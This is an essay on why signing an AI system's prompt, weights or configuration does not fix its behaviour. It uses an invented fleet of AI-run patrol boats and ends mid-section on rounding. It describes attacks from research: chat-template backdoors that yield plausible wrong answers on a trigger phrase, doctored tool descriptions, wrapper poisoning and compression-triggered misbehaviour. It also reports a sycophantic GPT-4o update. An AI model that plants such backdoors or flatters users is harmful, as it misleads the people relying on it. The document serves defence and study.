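# Why signing an AI system's prompt, configuration or weights does not fix what the system does

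## What a signature proves and how a signed file leads to an action

A digital signature is a value that someone computes from a file and a secret number, the private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the file, and the check fails if even one character has changed. Software publishers have long signed their programs so that a computer can refuse code that someone else wrote or altered. Organisations have now begun to sign the files that go into AI systems: the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), the prompt (the standing written instructions that a language model receives before its task) and the mission file (which gives an autonomous machine its task, area, time window and rules).

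An approver is a person who must sign such an input with their key before the system will accept it. Most approvers presumably care more about what the system will do with the file than about the file itself. The same signed file can lead to different behaviour, because behaviour also depends on which model reads the file, the software around that model, chance, information that arrives later and how the model interprets the words.

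In an invented case, the patrol order, a government has forty uncrewed boats, each run by a language model that reads sensor reports and picks the boat's next move. The boats accept a mission file only if three of five named officials have signed it. Three of them sign one that reads: "Keep unidentified vessels out of the zone for 72 hours; use force only against a vessel that shows hostile intent." The three officials read and understood the whole file, nobody stole a key, and the file reached all forty boats intact. These assumptions rule out the familiar failures of approval, such as an official signing without reading, but they do not settle what the boats will do.

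### From a file to a signature and back

Signing usually starts with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a string of bits of fixed length. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's specification, requires that nobody be able to find a file that produces a hash chosen in advance, or two different files with the same hash. The hash can then stand in for the file. Changing "72 hours" to "73 hours" in the patrol order produces a very different hash.

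Next the signer's device combines the hash with the private key. RSA, one of three techniques that NIST approves, is the easiest to follow. The public key is a pair of numbers *n* and *e*, the private key is a number *d*, and the three fit together so that raising a number to the power *d* and then to the power *e*, keeping only the remainder after division by *n*, gives the original number back. Leaving out some padding, with *h* for the hash and *s* for the signature:

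$$s = h^d \bmod n \qquad \text{(signing)}$$

$$h = s^e \bmod n \qquad \text{(verifying)}$$

With the toy values *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, a hash of 4 gives the signature 16, because 4⁷ = 16,384 leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33. A boat that receives the file computes 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4. It then hashes the file and checks that the result is also 4. If someone has altered the file so that its hash is now 5, the boat rejects it. A real *n* has hundreds of digits, which is meant to stop anyone from working out *d* from the public key.

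This calculation uses nothing about the order except its hash, so an order to sink every ferry in the zone could be signed and verified just as easily.

If a signature passes the check against a public key, somebody used the matching private key to make it. Identifying that person takes further evidence, so NIST separates verification, which is the calculation, from validation, which adds assurance that the claimed signer owns the key. Without that assurance, anyone with a working key pair could sign a message and attribute it to someone else. A certificate usually provides it. This is a small file in which a trusted authority signs a statement that a given key belongs to a given person. The signature is evidence of who signed only if the owner has also kept the private key secret.

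The security of the signature algorithms themselves is uncertain at the moment. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in NIST's newer post-quantum standards. They named no algorithm, so the public cannot yet tell which signatures, if any, are affected. NIST had already warned that the algorithms in the 2023 standard would probably not withstand a large quantum computer. A fleet commander has good reason to move to the newer algorithms, but even an unbreakable one would not narrow what the boats might do.

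When a boat validates the patrol order, it confirms that the holders of certain keys signed certain bytes, but not that the order is wise, safe to carry out, or still what the officials want. Nor does validation show what will happen next. Engineers can partly address the problem of outdated orders by adding a trusted timestamp and rejecting orders past a set age. That stops an adversary from replaying last month's order, but it doesn't help officials who change their minds an hour after signing unless they can get a second message through.

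### Three signatures out of five

The simplest way to require three approvals is to give each official a key and have the boat count valid signatures. The alternative is a threshold scheme. As *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) describes it, several parties hold shares of one private key and jointly compute a signature that is interchangeable with an ordinary one.

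One standard way to share a secret key among officials uses a parabola. The key is the height at which the curve crosses the vertical axis, and each official gets a different point elsewhere on the curve. Any three officials can work out the parabola, and so the key, from their points, but two officials' points leave every key possible. Threshold signing lets officials sign without reassembling the key. Each official uses their share to compute a partial result, and these results combine into one signature. NIST is still gathering designs and has scheduled 24 preview talks on them for 30 September and October 2026.

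Three counted signatures show which three officials approved. A joint signature looks like any other signature under a single public key, so an inquiry would need separate logs to learn who took part.

Either way, the threshold is good protection against theft. If each key had an independent 5 per cent chance of falling into an enemy's hands, the enemy would have about a 0.12 per cent chance of holding at least three of the five. Errors of judgement about the boats are not independent, because the officials read the same file, probably heard the same briefing, and lack the same knowledge of what the boats will meet at sea. If one official mispredicts what the fleet will do, the others are likely to mispredict it too, so a third signature adds little protection against such errors.

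### Signed models

The most developed scheme for signing AI files is OpenSSF Model Signing, from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a model as a folder containing the weights, configuration files, and a tokenizer that cuts text into the units the model processes. The signing program hashes each file and lists the file names and hashes in a manifest. It then signs the manifest once and stores the signature in a separate file beside the model. To verify the model, the user's software checks the signature on the manifest, recomputes the hashes of the files on disk and compares them with those in the manifest. A signed bundle is a set of files that one signature covers through such a manifest.

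The publisher signs a single list of files instead of signing each file separately, because separate signatures would let users combine validly signed files that were never meant to work together, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out. In the same walk-through, Red Hat signed IBM's Granite 3.2 2B model and verified it successfully. After Red Hat deleted the file config.json, verification failed, although the weights had not changed.

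The signer does not need to guard a permanent key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends giving the training system a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model and ties that model to a login identity. A public log records the event, so a rogue insider cannot secretly release a model under the company's name. The scheme is in use. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, reports that NVIDIA has signed every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM also signs its Granite models, but it calls the feature experimental, and its verification command skips some files in the folder.

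CoSAI distinguishes three claims that a signature can carry:

- integrity: this model has this hash;
- provenance: this process made the model from these inputs;
- property: the model has some stated quality, such as a score on a test.

A signature on a statement about a model's behaviour proves who made the statement, but not that the model will behave that way. If a supplier signs the claim that the patrol model identifies 98 per cent of fishing boats correctly, the navy can later prove that the supplier made the claim, and can stop trusting the supplier if the claim was false.

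CoSAI states that signing "does not inherently guarantee model performance, fairness, or robustness". Other descriptions are looser. Maruseac and colleagues write of verifying a model's "trustworthiness". When Google launched the signing software in April 2025, it wrote that the approach "guarantees that each model user can trust the model", provided nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. That condition addresses sabotage, but a model that honest engineers trained on uncompromised machines can still perform poorly. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped to build the format, advertises that signing helps developers "ensure consistent reproducibility across testing and production environments". Signing does help to establish that both environments hold the same files. Reproducing the outputs also requires the same software, hardware, settings and inputs, and the manifest lists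 none of these unless they are files in the folder.

### Signed prompts

By 2026, vendors of signing software were also offering to sign prompts. Keyfactor lists AI prompts among the things its SignServer product signs, and Encryption Consulting offers prompt signing on its code-signing platform. No dedicated standard for prompt signing existed by mid-2026, according to Encryption Consulting, so these products reuse general certificate and signature formats.

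Keyfactor's *What is Prompt Signing?* describes how a signed directive reaches an AI agent. When an author writes a directive, a central service checks that the author may issue directives of that type and signs it with a key that never leaves protected hardware. The directive, signature and certificates are sent together to the machine that runs the agent. A verifier there checks the signature and its age, and traces the certificates to an authority that the organisation controls. The agent receives the text only after these checks pass. For high-risk directives, Keyfactor suggests a second signature from a security approver, or a confirming signature after a review period.

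Keyfactor recommends signing only those agent inputs that are written in advance, have an identifiable issuer, and could do real harm if unauthorised. These include system prompts, task specifications and lists of permitted tools, but not users' chat messages, retrieved documents, tool results or the model's own intermediate reasoning. In the patrol case, the mission file meets these criteria, but the radar tracks and radio calls do not.

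Both vendors state the strict guarantee accurately. Keyfactor writes that signing proves who issued a directive and that nobody changed it, but not that the directive is safe. It adds that signing does not cover what the agent reads after launch. Encryption Consulting writes that signing stops tampering with a stored prompt, blocks directives from a hijacked system that lacks a valid key and, with timestamps, partly stops replays. It says signing does not stop prompt injection (text that an outsider places among the agent's inputs to change what the agent does) when the text arrives in a user's message or a retrieved document.

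Some vendors' marketing claims more than a signature can prove. In Security Point Break's *You Wouldn't Run Unsigned Code* (2026), Keyfactor executive Ellen Boehm Alkiewicz credits prompt signing with "deterministic protection against prompt injection", but her own company's scope rules contradict this for the most common routes of attack. Keyfactor also presents the signed records as a way to show that "every AI agent action originated from a verified, authorized instruction". This can be true if "originated" means only that a signed prompt was present when the agent acted, but no signature can show that the instruction called for the action. DigiCert (2026) makes a broader claim in its announcement of identities and policy controls for AI agents: "ensuring every action is attributable, controlled".

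Signature verification checks a prompt's exact bytes, so changing a line ending makes the check fail even if the meaning stays the same. Keyfactor's guide warns that every tool must preserve line endings for this reason, but it also wrongly claims that "Prompt signing only cares about the intention of the directive." An unaltered prompt passes the check even if the model interprets it in a way no approver intended.

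### How far the comparison with code signing holds

Vendors present prompt signing as code signing for a new kind of file, which is a fair description of the procedure. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018) describes a developer who submits code, a signer who checks the developer's authority, and a verifier who checks the result before the code runs. Two or more trusted people may have to approve a signature. The paper also lists the signing of malicious code as a threat, so even in ordinary code signing, the value of a signature depends on prior review.

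Keyfactor acknowledges that a compiled program gives the same outputs for the same inputs, while a prompt may give different ones depending on the model version, the context, random sampling, and even the tone of the input. Its guide *How to Prevent Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI Systems* nevertheless calls this difference "irrelevant" to keeping systems from unauthorised activity, though a later section admits that an agent may not interpret a directive as its signer expected. The difference is irrelevant to proving a file's origin and integrity, but it matters a great deal to anyone who signs a file to control what the system does.

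A processor's published design defines what each instruction in a compiled program does, but no such definition exists for a prompt. Its effect depends on the model that processes it. The model is a separate set of files, which someone else may change while the signed prompt stays the same, much as a signed script can behave differently if someone else chooses the interpreter.

Signing ordinary code does not fully determine what a program does either, because programs also depend on their inputs and settings. The security blog Unmitigated Risk (2025) describes how attackers can produce any number of malicious Windows programs that all carry the same trusted signature, without breaking any cryptography. Still, reviewers can at least run a fixed program on a given input and expect the same bytes to produce the same result later. To expect the same of a prompt, they would have to keep much more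 constant.

### From the signed order to a boat's action

Aboard a boat, the signature check comes first and takes a fraction of a second. Software then passes the mission file and descriptions of the tools the model may use (steer, hail and fire) to the chat template, a small program that turns instructions and messages into the exact text the model receives. The model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. The runtime, meaning the software, hardware and settings that run the model, selects one piece and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the output forms a command. The boat's control software carries out the command unless ordinary code outside the model blocks it. The cycle starts again when new radar tracks and radio messages arrive. In Keyfactor's reference design, the verifier checks a directive at launch and again when someone updates it, so the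 later cycles do not require a new signature.

In symbols, the system draws each action from a probability distribution:

$$P(\text{action} \mid \text{weights, template and tools, prompt, runtime, context})$$

The vertical bar means "given". Context stands for everything the model receives while working besides the signed input.

| Term | In the patrol order | Does the signature on the mission file fix it? |
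|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model aboard each boat | No, though a separate model signature can |
| Template and tools | The program that lays out the text, and the commands on offer | No, unless the officials sign them too |
| Prompt | The mission file | Yes |
| Runtime | Onboard computer, software and sampling settings | No |
| Context | Radar tracks, camera reports, radio calls, the boat's earlier moves | No; most of it does not exist yet |

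Write *a* for the action, *p* for the prompt, and *w*, *t*, *r* and *c* for the weights, template and tools, runtime and context. An official who knows only the prompt faces an average over everything else:

$$P(a \mid p) = \sum_{w,t,r,c} P(a \mid w,t,p,r,c)\; P(w,t,r,c \mid p)$$

The first factor is the system's behaviour in one fully specified situation, and the second is the probability that this situation arises. The signature holds *p* constant in both but does not fix the remaining terms. If each boat chooses an action once a minute, the fleet makes 172,800 draws in 72 hours, all under the same signed sentence and nearly all in contexts that no approver has seen. The officials could narrow the sum by signing the weights and the template as well, but they cannot sign inputs that do not exist yet, such as the radar picture at hour fifty.

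## Changing the model, template or settings around a signed prompt

Besides the signed mission file, each patrol boat loads weights (perhaps with a fine-tuned add-on), a tokenizer, a chat template, tool definitions and decoding settings, and runs them on serving software. An engineer, a supplier or an intruder can change any of these without invalidating the mission file's signature.

A fine-tuned add-on adapts a model to a job without editing the original weights file. In a common type called LoRA, the software takes a large table of weights *W* and adds the product of two thin tables, *B* and *A*:

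$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while *B* and *A* may hold only 65,536 between them. *B* and *A* come in a small separate file, so a signature check on the file that holds *W* passes with or without the add-on, even though the boat computes with *W′*.

Tool definitions describe the commands a model can use. Suppose someone changes the description of "fire" from "fires at the selected vessel" to "fires a warning shot ahead of the selected vessel", but the gun still fires at the vessel. The model would then apply the order's limit on force to what it takes to be a warning shot. According to Arif, Lou and Zheng's *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), Mo and colleagues showed in 2025 that doctored descriptions can steer an agent towards a malicious tool.

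Decoding settings control how the runtime picks from the options that the model has scored. The best known is the temperature *T*, which turns a score *z* for each option into a probability:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Real models score pieces of text, but suppose for simplicity that a boat's model scores whole actions and gives "hold" 3, "hail" 2 and "fire" 0.

| Temperature | Hold | Hail | Fire |
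|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% |

Changing the temperature, a single number in a settings file, multiplies the chance of firing by more than fifty. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes two further settings that cut off unlikely options. Top-k keeps only the *k* most probable options, so a value of 2 would rule out firing at every temperature in the table. Top-p keeps the smallest set of options whose probabilities add up to more than *p*. With *p* at 0.95, it excludes "fire" at temperature 1 but not at temperature 2.

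The next table compares three signatures. It assumes that the boat's software checks the signature and then loads exactly the files it has checked.

| Part of the system | Signature on the prompt | Signature on the weights | Signature on the whole bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt or mission file | Yes | No | Yes |
| Original weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuned add-on | No | No | Yes, if the bundle includes it |
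| Compressed copy of the weights | No | No | Only if the signer hashed that copy |
| Chat template and tokenizer | No | Only if they share a file with the weights | Yes |
| Tool definitions | No | No | Yes, if the bundle includes them |
| Decoding settings | No | No | Yes, unless the software overrides them |
| Serving software | No | No | Only if the bundle includes the program |
| Hardware | No | No | No |
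| Context | No | No | No |

A company that hosts a model on its own servers can also change other parts of the system without changing the weights. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists safety classifiers, document retrieval, limits on computing effort, and the routing rules that decide which model handles a request.

### One name, several models

Most third-party software reaches a hosted model through an API, an interface for sending text to the provider's servers and getting a reply. Each request names a model, and the provider decides which weights that name refers to. If the provider assigns the name to different weights, the same request with the same signed prompt goes to a different model. Many providers also offer dated names, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, that should always refer to one fixed version.

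Providers deliberately reassign some model names to newer versions. DeepSeek has offered the name deepseek-chat since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases under that name in nineteen months. Google tells customers that the automatically updated name of a Gemini model always points to the latest stable version. Customers can follow these changes by reading the release notes. Abraham and Bucknall use the term "silent update" only for a change that the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and a date.

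Researchers were measuring such shifts before language models became common. In 2022 Chen, Zaharia and Zou found significant changes over time in a third of the commercial machine-learning services they tested. Their 2023 paper, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that these versions were openly presented as different. The comparison therefore measured how updates affect behaviour, not how often providers change a model that customers believe is fixed.

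On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, without changing its name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began to roll the update back on 28 April. The same signed prompt, pasted into ChatGPT before and after the update, would have run on two different models with the same name.

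*OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*, a summary on the forum of the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces the behaviour to several training changes, including a new signal based on user feedback, that together weakened the model's main reward signal. Nobody had tampered with anything. The update did well in offline evaluations and limited trials with users, and OpenAI gave too little weight to expert testers who felt that something was slightly off. Major updates were not rare, either. The developer Simon Willison (2025) notes that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five since its launch.

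To detect unannounced changes, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (each one company's service for one model) at ten providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and recorded the reported probabilities for the first piece of the reply. These probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so they flagged a change only when the average moved far outside its usual range. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

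Of the 37 changes in output, 34 affected open-weight models. Anyone can download these models, so customers might reasonably have expected the host to keep serving one known file. In one case, at the host Chutes, the probabilities stayed the same while the words attached to them changed, which suggests that someone had altered the tokenizer. The researchers asked four companies about earlier findings. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The method cannot distinguish new weights from a new server program, so the causes of the 37 changes are unknown.

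A follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), used a probe that needs only the text of the reply, so it also works on services that do not report probabilities. The team searched for short inputs on which a model, with its temperature at the minimum, was almost exactly undecided between two replies. After even a tiny change to the model, one of the two replies stops appearing. They checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One of the eight changed because Together AI, according to its own changelog, began on 29 January to send requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many weights.

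Eight changes in that period come to roughly 2.4 per endpoint per year, compared with 0.86 in the earlier study. The two studies sampled different endpoints with different methods, so the higher figure is weak evidence that changes have become more frequent. At either rate, a prompt used for a year has a fair chance of running on a system that its approvers never tried.

There is also evidence of stability. The 2025 study detected no change on any of OpenAI's 19 endpoints, including a dated version of GPT-4o that it followed from June to December. A dated name probably does give real protection at some providers. The difficulty is that customers have to take the provider's word for it. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that serve their own models:

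- all nine offer dated or otherwise versioned names;
- five document a name that customers can pin to one version;
- two publish a list of which version each general name currently stands for;
- none gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering them is the one in its published safety evaluation.

One person assigned the scores, and a co-author then audited the evidence. The scores rest on public documents and ordinary API access, so they describe what the companies disclose, not what they do internally. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" without linking them to a dated version that customers can request. Even when a reply includes a dated name, the provider has filled in that field itself. Outsiders could run their own tests, but six of the nine companies have terms that forbid or may discourage benchmarking.

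An update can harm a particular user even if it improves the model overall. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites earlier research which found that silent updates often make existing prompts work less well, and that a new version can improve on average while failing at specific tasks the old one handled. Suppose the old patrol model judges 900 of 1,000 test encounters correctly, and a new one corrects 70 of its mistakes but gets 20 of the old successes wrong. The new model scores 950, so the supplier can truthfully advertise an improvement, but the officials would still want to know whether the 20 new mistakes involved fishing boats.

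### A different template around the same weights

The chat template is a program that runs before every reply, so it can add text of its own. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested how much someone could change by editing only the template.

They tested eighteen open-weight models from seven families, with between one billion and 72 billion weights, and did not change the weights. For each model they prepared an altered template that behaved normally unless the user's message contained a chosen phrase, in which case it instructed the model to give plausible wrong answers. They tested the original and altered templates, each with and without the phrase. Every model answered 500 factual questions in each of these four conditions, giving about 36,000 answers in all.

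The models answered 89.6 per cent of questions correctly on average with the original template and no phrase, and 14.8 per cent with the altered template and the phrase together. With only the phrase or only the altered template, accuracy changed by an average of 1.7 percentage points. With both, accuracy fell to 0.2 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B but only to 25 per cent for the Qwen family.

The wrong answers were fluent and easy to believe. With the original template, a model correctly answered that Nikola Tesla's father had originally wanted him to become a priest, but with the altered one it answered a medical doctor. Ordinary spot checks would miss this because, without the phrase, the altered template gives the model exactly the same text as the original.

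Fogel and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on four serving programs, and the results differed by less than 5 per cent on average. They also tested three models as tool-using agents. In AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, altered templates made two models carry out the attacker's task in 61 and 69 per cent of cases, and the third in 19 per cent. When the third model did not carry out the attacker's task, it was usually because it used up its allowance of reasoning text or concentrated on the user's task, not because it recognised and refused the instruction.

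Fogel and colleagues built these templates to do damage, so the figures show how much a template can affect a model but are little evidence of how often templates go wrong in practice. Innocent mistakes can matter too, because models depend on the formatting they were trained with, and the wrong format can degrade their answers or stop them from working. In earlier research that Fogel and colleagues cite, a mismatch between the training and deployed formats led models to comply with requests they would otherwise have refused.

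A signature on the weights reveals a changed template only if it also covers the template, which depends on how the publisher packages the files. GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, stores the template and the weights in one file, so a signature on that file covers both. But model developers typically release uncompressed weights, and volunteers make and upload most of the GGUF versions, so the developer's signature does not cover those files. In April 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face held more than 1.8 million GGUF files containing 3,130 distinct templates, and Fogel and colleagues report that people redistribute these files without signatures. The site's security scans did not flag the altered models that the researchers uploaded.

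Fogel and colleagues propose comparing the template in a downloaded file with the one the developer published. This would expose their own edits, which added fewer than ten lines. It would also flag every template that an organisation has customised for good reasons, such as adding safety rules. In one of their tests, safety instructions in both the template and the system prompt raised models' refusal rate for malicious requests by 12.5 per cent on average, with no refusals of harmless ones. Banning all template changes would prevent such improvements. An organisation can instead approve and sign its customised version.

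### Signing only some of the files

In an August 2026 study, Arif and colleagues tested what happens when a team signs the weights or the software package but not the files around them. The study covers wrappers, which are scripts that build a model's input and format its output, and the configuration files that those scripts read. The researchers prepared a wrapper and a configuration file that changed the final output only when used together, and tried the pair on fifteen models. For safety, the change was a harmless banner.

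On the five models in the main experiment, the banner appeared in 91 to 100 per cent of outputs with no defence, and in 75 to 82 per cent when a signature covered only the other files. The signature probably did not cause this drop, because it did nothing to the unsigned files. The researchers attribute the values below 100 per cent to the way software displays, parses and filters the output. They also found that the underlying answers mostly stayed the same, with accuracy on most of the benchmark tasks changing by less than one percentage point. In this attack, the user can receive altered output even when the model itself works correctly.

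Arif and colleagues argue that the attack is "prevented by construction" if the team signs the whole release, including the wrapper and configuration, and checks it when the model runs. They did not test this experimentally, but the argument is sound, because a changed wrapper has a different hash and the software refuses to load it. The researchers add that publishers on open model-sharing sites rarely sign whole releases, because they treat templates and configuration as files for users to edit. They also acknowledge that their own runtime check, which compares the wrapper with a trusted copy, will pass if the trusted copy is already malicious.

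### Compressing signed weights

Quantization compresses a model by replacing each weight with the nearest of a small number of permitted values. A model with eight billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the compressed version may fit on a boat's computer when the original would not.

Suppose a model scores the action "hail" by adding four weights, 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and 0.04. Compression rounds them to multiples of 0.1, giving 0.7, −0.3, 0.1 and 0, so the score falls from 0.55 to 0.50. If "hold" scores 0.52 both before and after, the original model hails the vessel and the compressed model holds its position. Rounding would not have changed the action if the two scores had been further apart.

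The compressed file has a new hash, so the signature on the original weights does not cover it. Someone must decide whether to approve it as a new model. Users of hosted models often cannot tell that this decision is needed. Of seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed the precision at which it serves each model. Together AI serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, while Groq does not disclose the precision at which it serves the same model.

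In a 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues removed varying fractions of the weights from five small models. Removing about one weight in a thousand shifted the probabilities for the next piece of text enough for their method to detect the change reliably. A test based on multiple-choice algebra questions became reliable only when about one weight in sixteen was gone. A model's probabilities can evidently change well before its benchmark scores do. Rounding shifts many weights slightly instead of deleting a few, so these fractions do not translate into an error rate for quantized models. They do suggest that an unchanged benchmark score is weak evidence of unchanged behaviour in close cases, which are common on a patrol.

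A more serious concern is that an attacker can prepare a model that looks harmless at full precision but misbehaves once someone compresses it. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) reports an 88.7 per cent success rate for such an attack in 2025 but does not name the study, so it is unclear what counted as success.

Sharif's document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that individuals can submit to the internet's main standards body. It would give each compressed file its own signed record, identifying the original weights and the compression tool and giving the rounding error in every layer. A user could reject a file with abnormally large errors. The record would establish where the file came from and catch crude tampering, but it would not limit how much the behaviour could change. In the example above, an error of 0.05 was enough to change the action. An attacker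 who designed the original weights with the rounding in mind could presumably also keep the errors within the normal range.

Add-ons raise the same question of approval, and outside monitoring is least likely to catch them. In tests on a small Qwen model, Chauvin and colleagues found that 256 steps of LoRA training changed the weights about 250 times less than the same number of steps of ordinary fine-tuning. Every detection method they tried had trouble detecting LoRA changes. An operator who holds the files can detect them with a signature check, because any edit changes the hash and an unlisted add-on is missing from the manifest.

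### Signing everything

An engineer might reply that the signature should cover more in all these cases. The navy could put the compressed weights, add-ons, tokenizer, template, tool definitions, settings and serving program into one signed bundle, and write the bundle's hash into the mission file. The three officials would then approve the order for use with that exact bundle, and a boat would not start if its bundle didn't match the hash.

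This is worth doing for the patrol boats because it would stop an unapproved model update, an altered template, a swapped wrapper or an extra add-on, as long as the checking software is intact. It would also stop unauthorised changes to standing instructions. In three incidents in 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt. The company blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. A required signature could have blocked all three if the people responsible had no access to the key.

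Hosted models are harder to verify because customers cannot hash files on someone else's servers. This is at least partly the hosts' choice. Abraham and Bucknall found that the host Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so a customer can request the same version again. Sharif proposes that the provider sign each output together with the hash of the weights that produced it, and support the signature with evidence from the server's hardware. Without that evidence, the signature shows only that the provider claims to have used those weights.

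The reply also has to reach the customer intact. Many coding agents send their traffic through a relay that can read and rewrite the model's commands. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, cite a survey of 428 commercial relays, nine of which inserted code into replies. They built a scheme in which the provider signs the commands before they reach the relay. In their tests, the scheme rejected every altered reply and added 0.0167 per cent to the response time.

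The main drawback of signing everything is that nothing can change without new approval. If engineers find a security hole in the serving program at hour twenty of the patrol, they need approval from three officials and a working radio link before they can fix it. Freezing the software usually matters little for a 72-hour order, but under a standing order that runs for years, it means either frequent approvals or boats with known faults. An approver who had insisted on signing each release behind deepseek-chat would have been asked to sign about every two months for model changes alone.

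Freezing a hosted model may be impossible, because providers retire old versions. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September. An order that permitted only that version would have stopped working on Anthropic's API 143 days before it stopped working on Amazon's service.

Frequent approvals also make each approval less meaningful. Cabinet-level officials can read a one-sentence order, but they cannot usefully read a template of hundreds of lines or a model's billions of weights, so in practice they would sign a hash that engineers gave them. It would be more honest for a technical authority to test and sign the bundle, and for the officials to sign an order that names it. An inquiry could then see who vouched for which part. The officials would still depend on the engineers'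 judgement of how the order and the bundle will work together.

Full signing also doesn't stop the right people from approving a bad file. OpenAI itself released the April 2025 version of GPT-4o after it did well in evaluations, so a signature on it would have been valid. Requiring customers to approve each new version would have helped those who waited, because they would have kept the old model, but anyone who relied on the same evaluations would probably have approved the new one. Signed weights can also contain behaviour that someone hid on purpose.

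Finally, a machine can fail while running the correct bundle of files. According to a 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues, faults in Anthropic's serving infrastructure degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. Checking a hash of the weights does not reveal a misconfigured server. Even when both are working properly, two boats with identical bundles may choose different actions.

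## Why identical inputs can give different outputs

Suppose boats 7 and 12 run the same signed bundle and receive the same radar picture of an approaching trawler. Boat 7 hails the trawler while boat 12 holds its position, although both computers are working properly. One possible reason is that runtimes usually choose words partly at random. Even with that randomness turned off, tiny rounding differences can change which word scores highest.

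### Drawing the next word

A language model builds text from a fixed list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The temperature formula shown earlier, known as softmax, gives each token its probability. The number of possible texts grows very fast with length. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on variation in AI agents, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate that a list of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ continuations of twenty tokens.

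At any temperature above zero, the runtime picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability. In the earlier example, a boat's model at temperature 1 gave "hold" 70.5 per cent, "hail" 26.0 per cent and "fire" 3.5 per cent. The runtime generates a number between 0 and 1. It chooses "hold" if the number is below 0.705, "hail" if it is between 0.705 and 0.965, and "fire" if it is higher. If the runtime generates 0.83 on boat 7 and 0.41 on boat 12, boat 7 hails and boat 12 holds.

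These numbers come from a pseudo-random number generator, a formula that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a random-looking sequence. Runs with the same seed would draw the same numbers, but runtimes commonly use a new seed for each request.

The draw often changes only the wording of a chatbot's reply, but in an agent it can change an action and everything that follows. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-support agent that receives the same message in several runs. It might ask a clarifying question in one run, check the account in another and recommend passing the case to a human in a third. On patrol, boat 7 may get a radio reply to its hail, which becomes part of the context for its next decision, while boat 12 gets no reply. Within minutes the two boats face different situations, even though they started in the same one.

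### Rounding at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, because runtimes then take the highest-scoring token every time. But the scores can change slightly from run to run, so the output can still differ.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, trace the problem to limited numerical precision, especially in bfloat16. This common 16-bit number format stores only seven binary digits after the leading one. Between 8 and 16 it can represent only multiples of 0.0625. If "hold" scores 12.0, the next score down is 11.9375. Suppose "hail" has that score and no other option comes close:

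$$P(\text{hold}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(12.0 - 11.9375)}} \approx 51.6\%, \qquad P(\text{hail}) \approx 48.4\%$$

A score is a sum of many products, and because the processor rounds as it adds, the total depends on the order of the additions. Suppose scoring "hail" ends with adding 11.9375, 0.03 and 0.03, and numbers near 12 are stored in steps of 0.0625. If the processor adds from left to right, each 0.03 is less than half a step, so rounding removes it both times and the total stays at 11.9375. If it adds the two small numbers first, they make 0.06, which is almost a full step, and the total rounds up to 12.0. Processors often keep extra digits during a sum, which makes such cases rarer but does not prevent them.

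| Score for "hold" | Score for "hail" | Choice at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| 12.0 | 11.9375 | Hold |
| 12.0 | 12.0 | Whichever the software's tie rule favours |
| 11.9375 | 12.0 | Hail |

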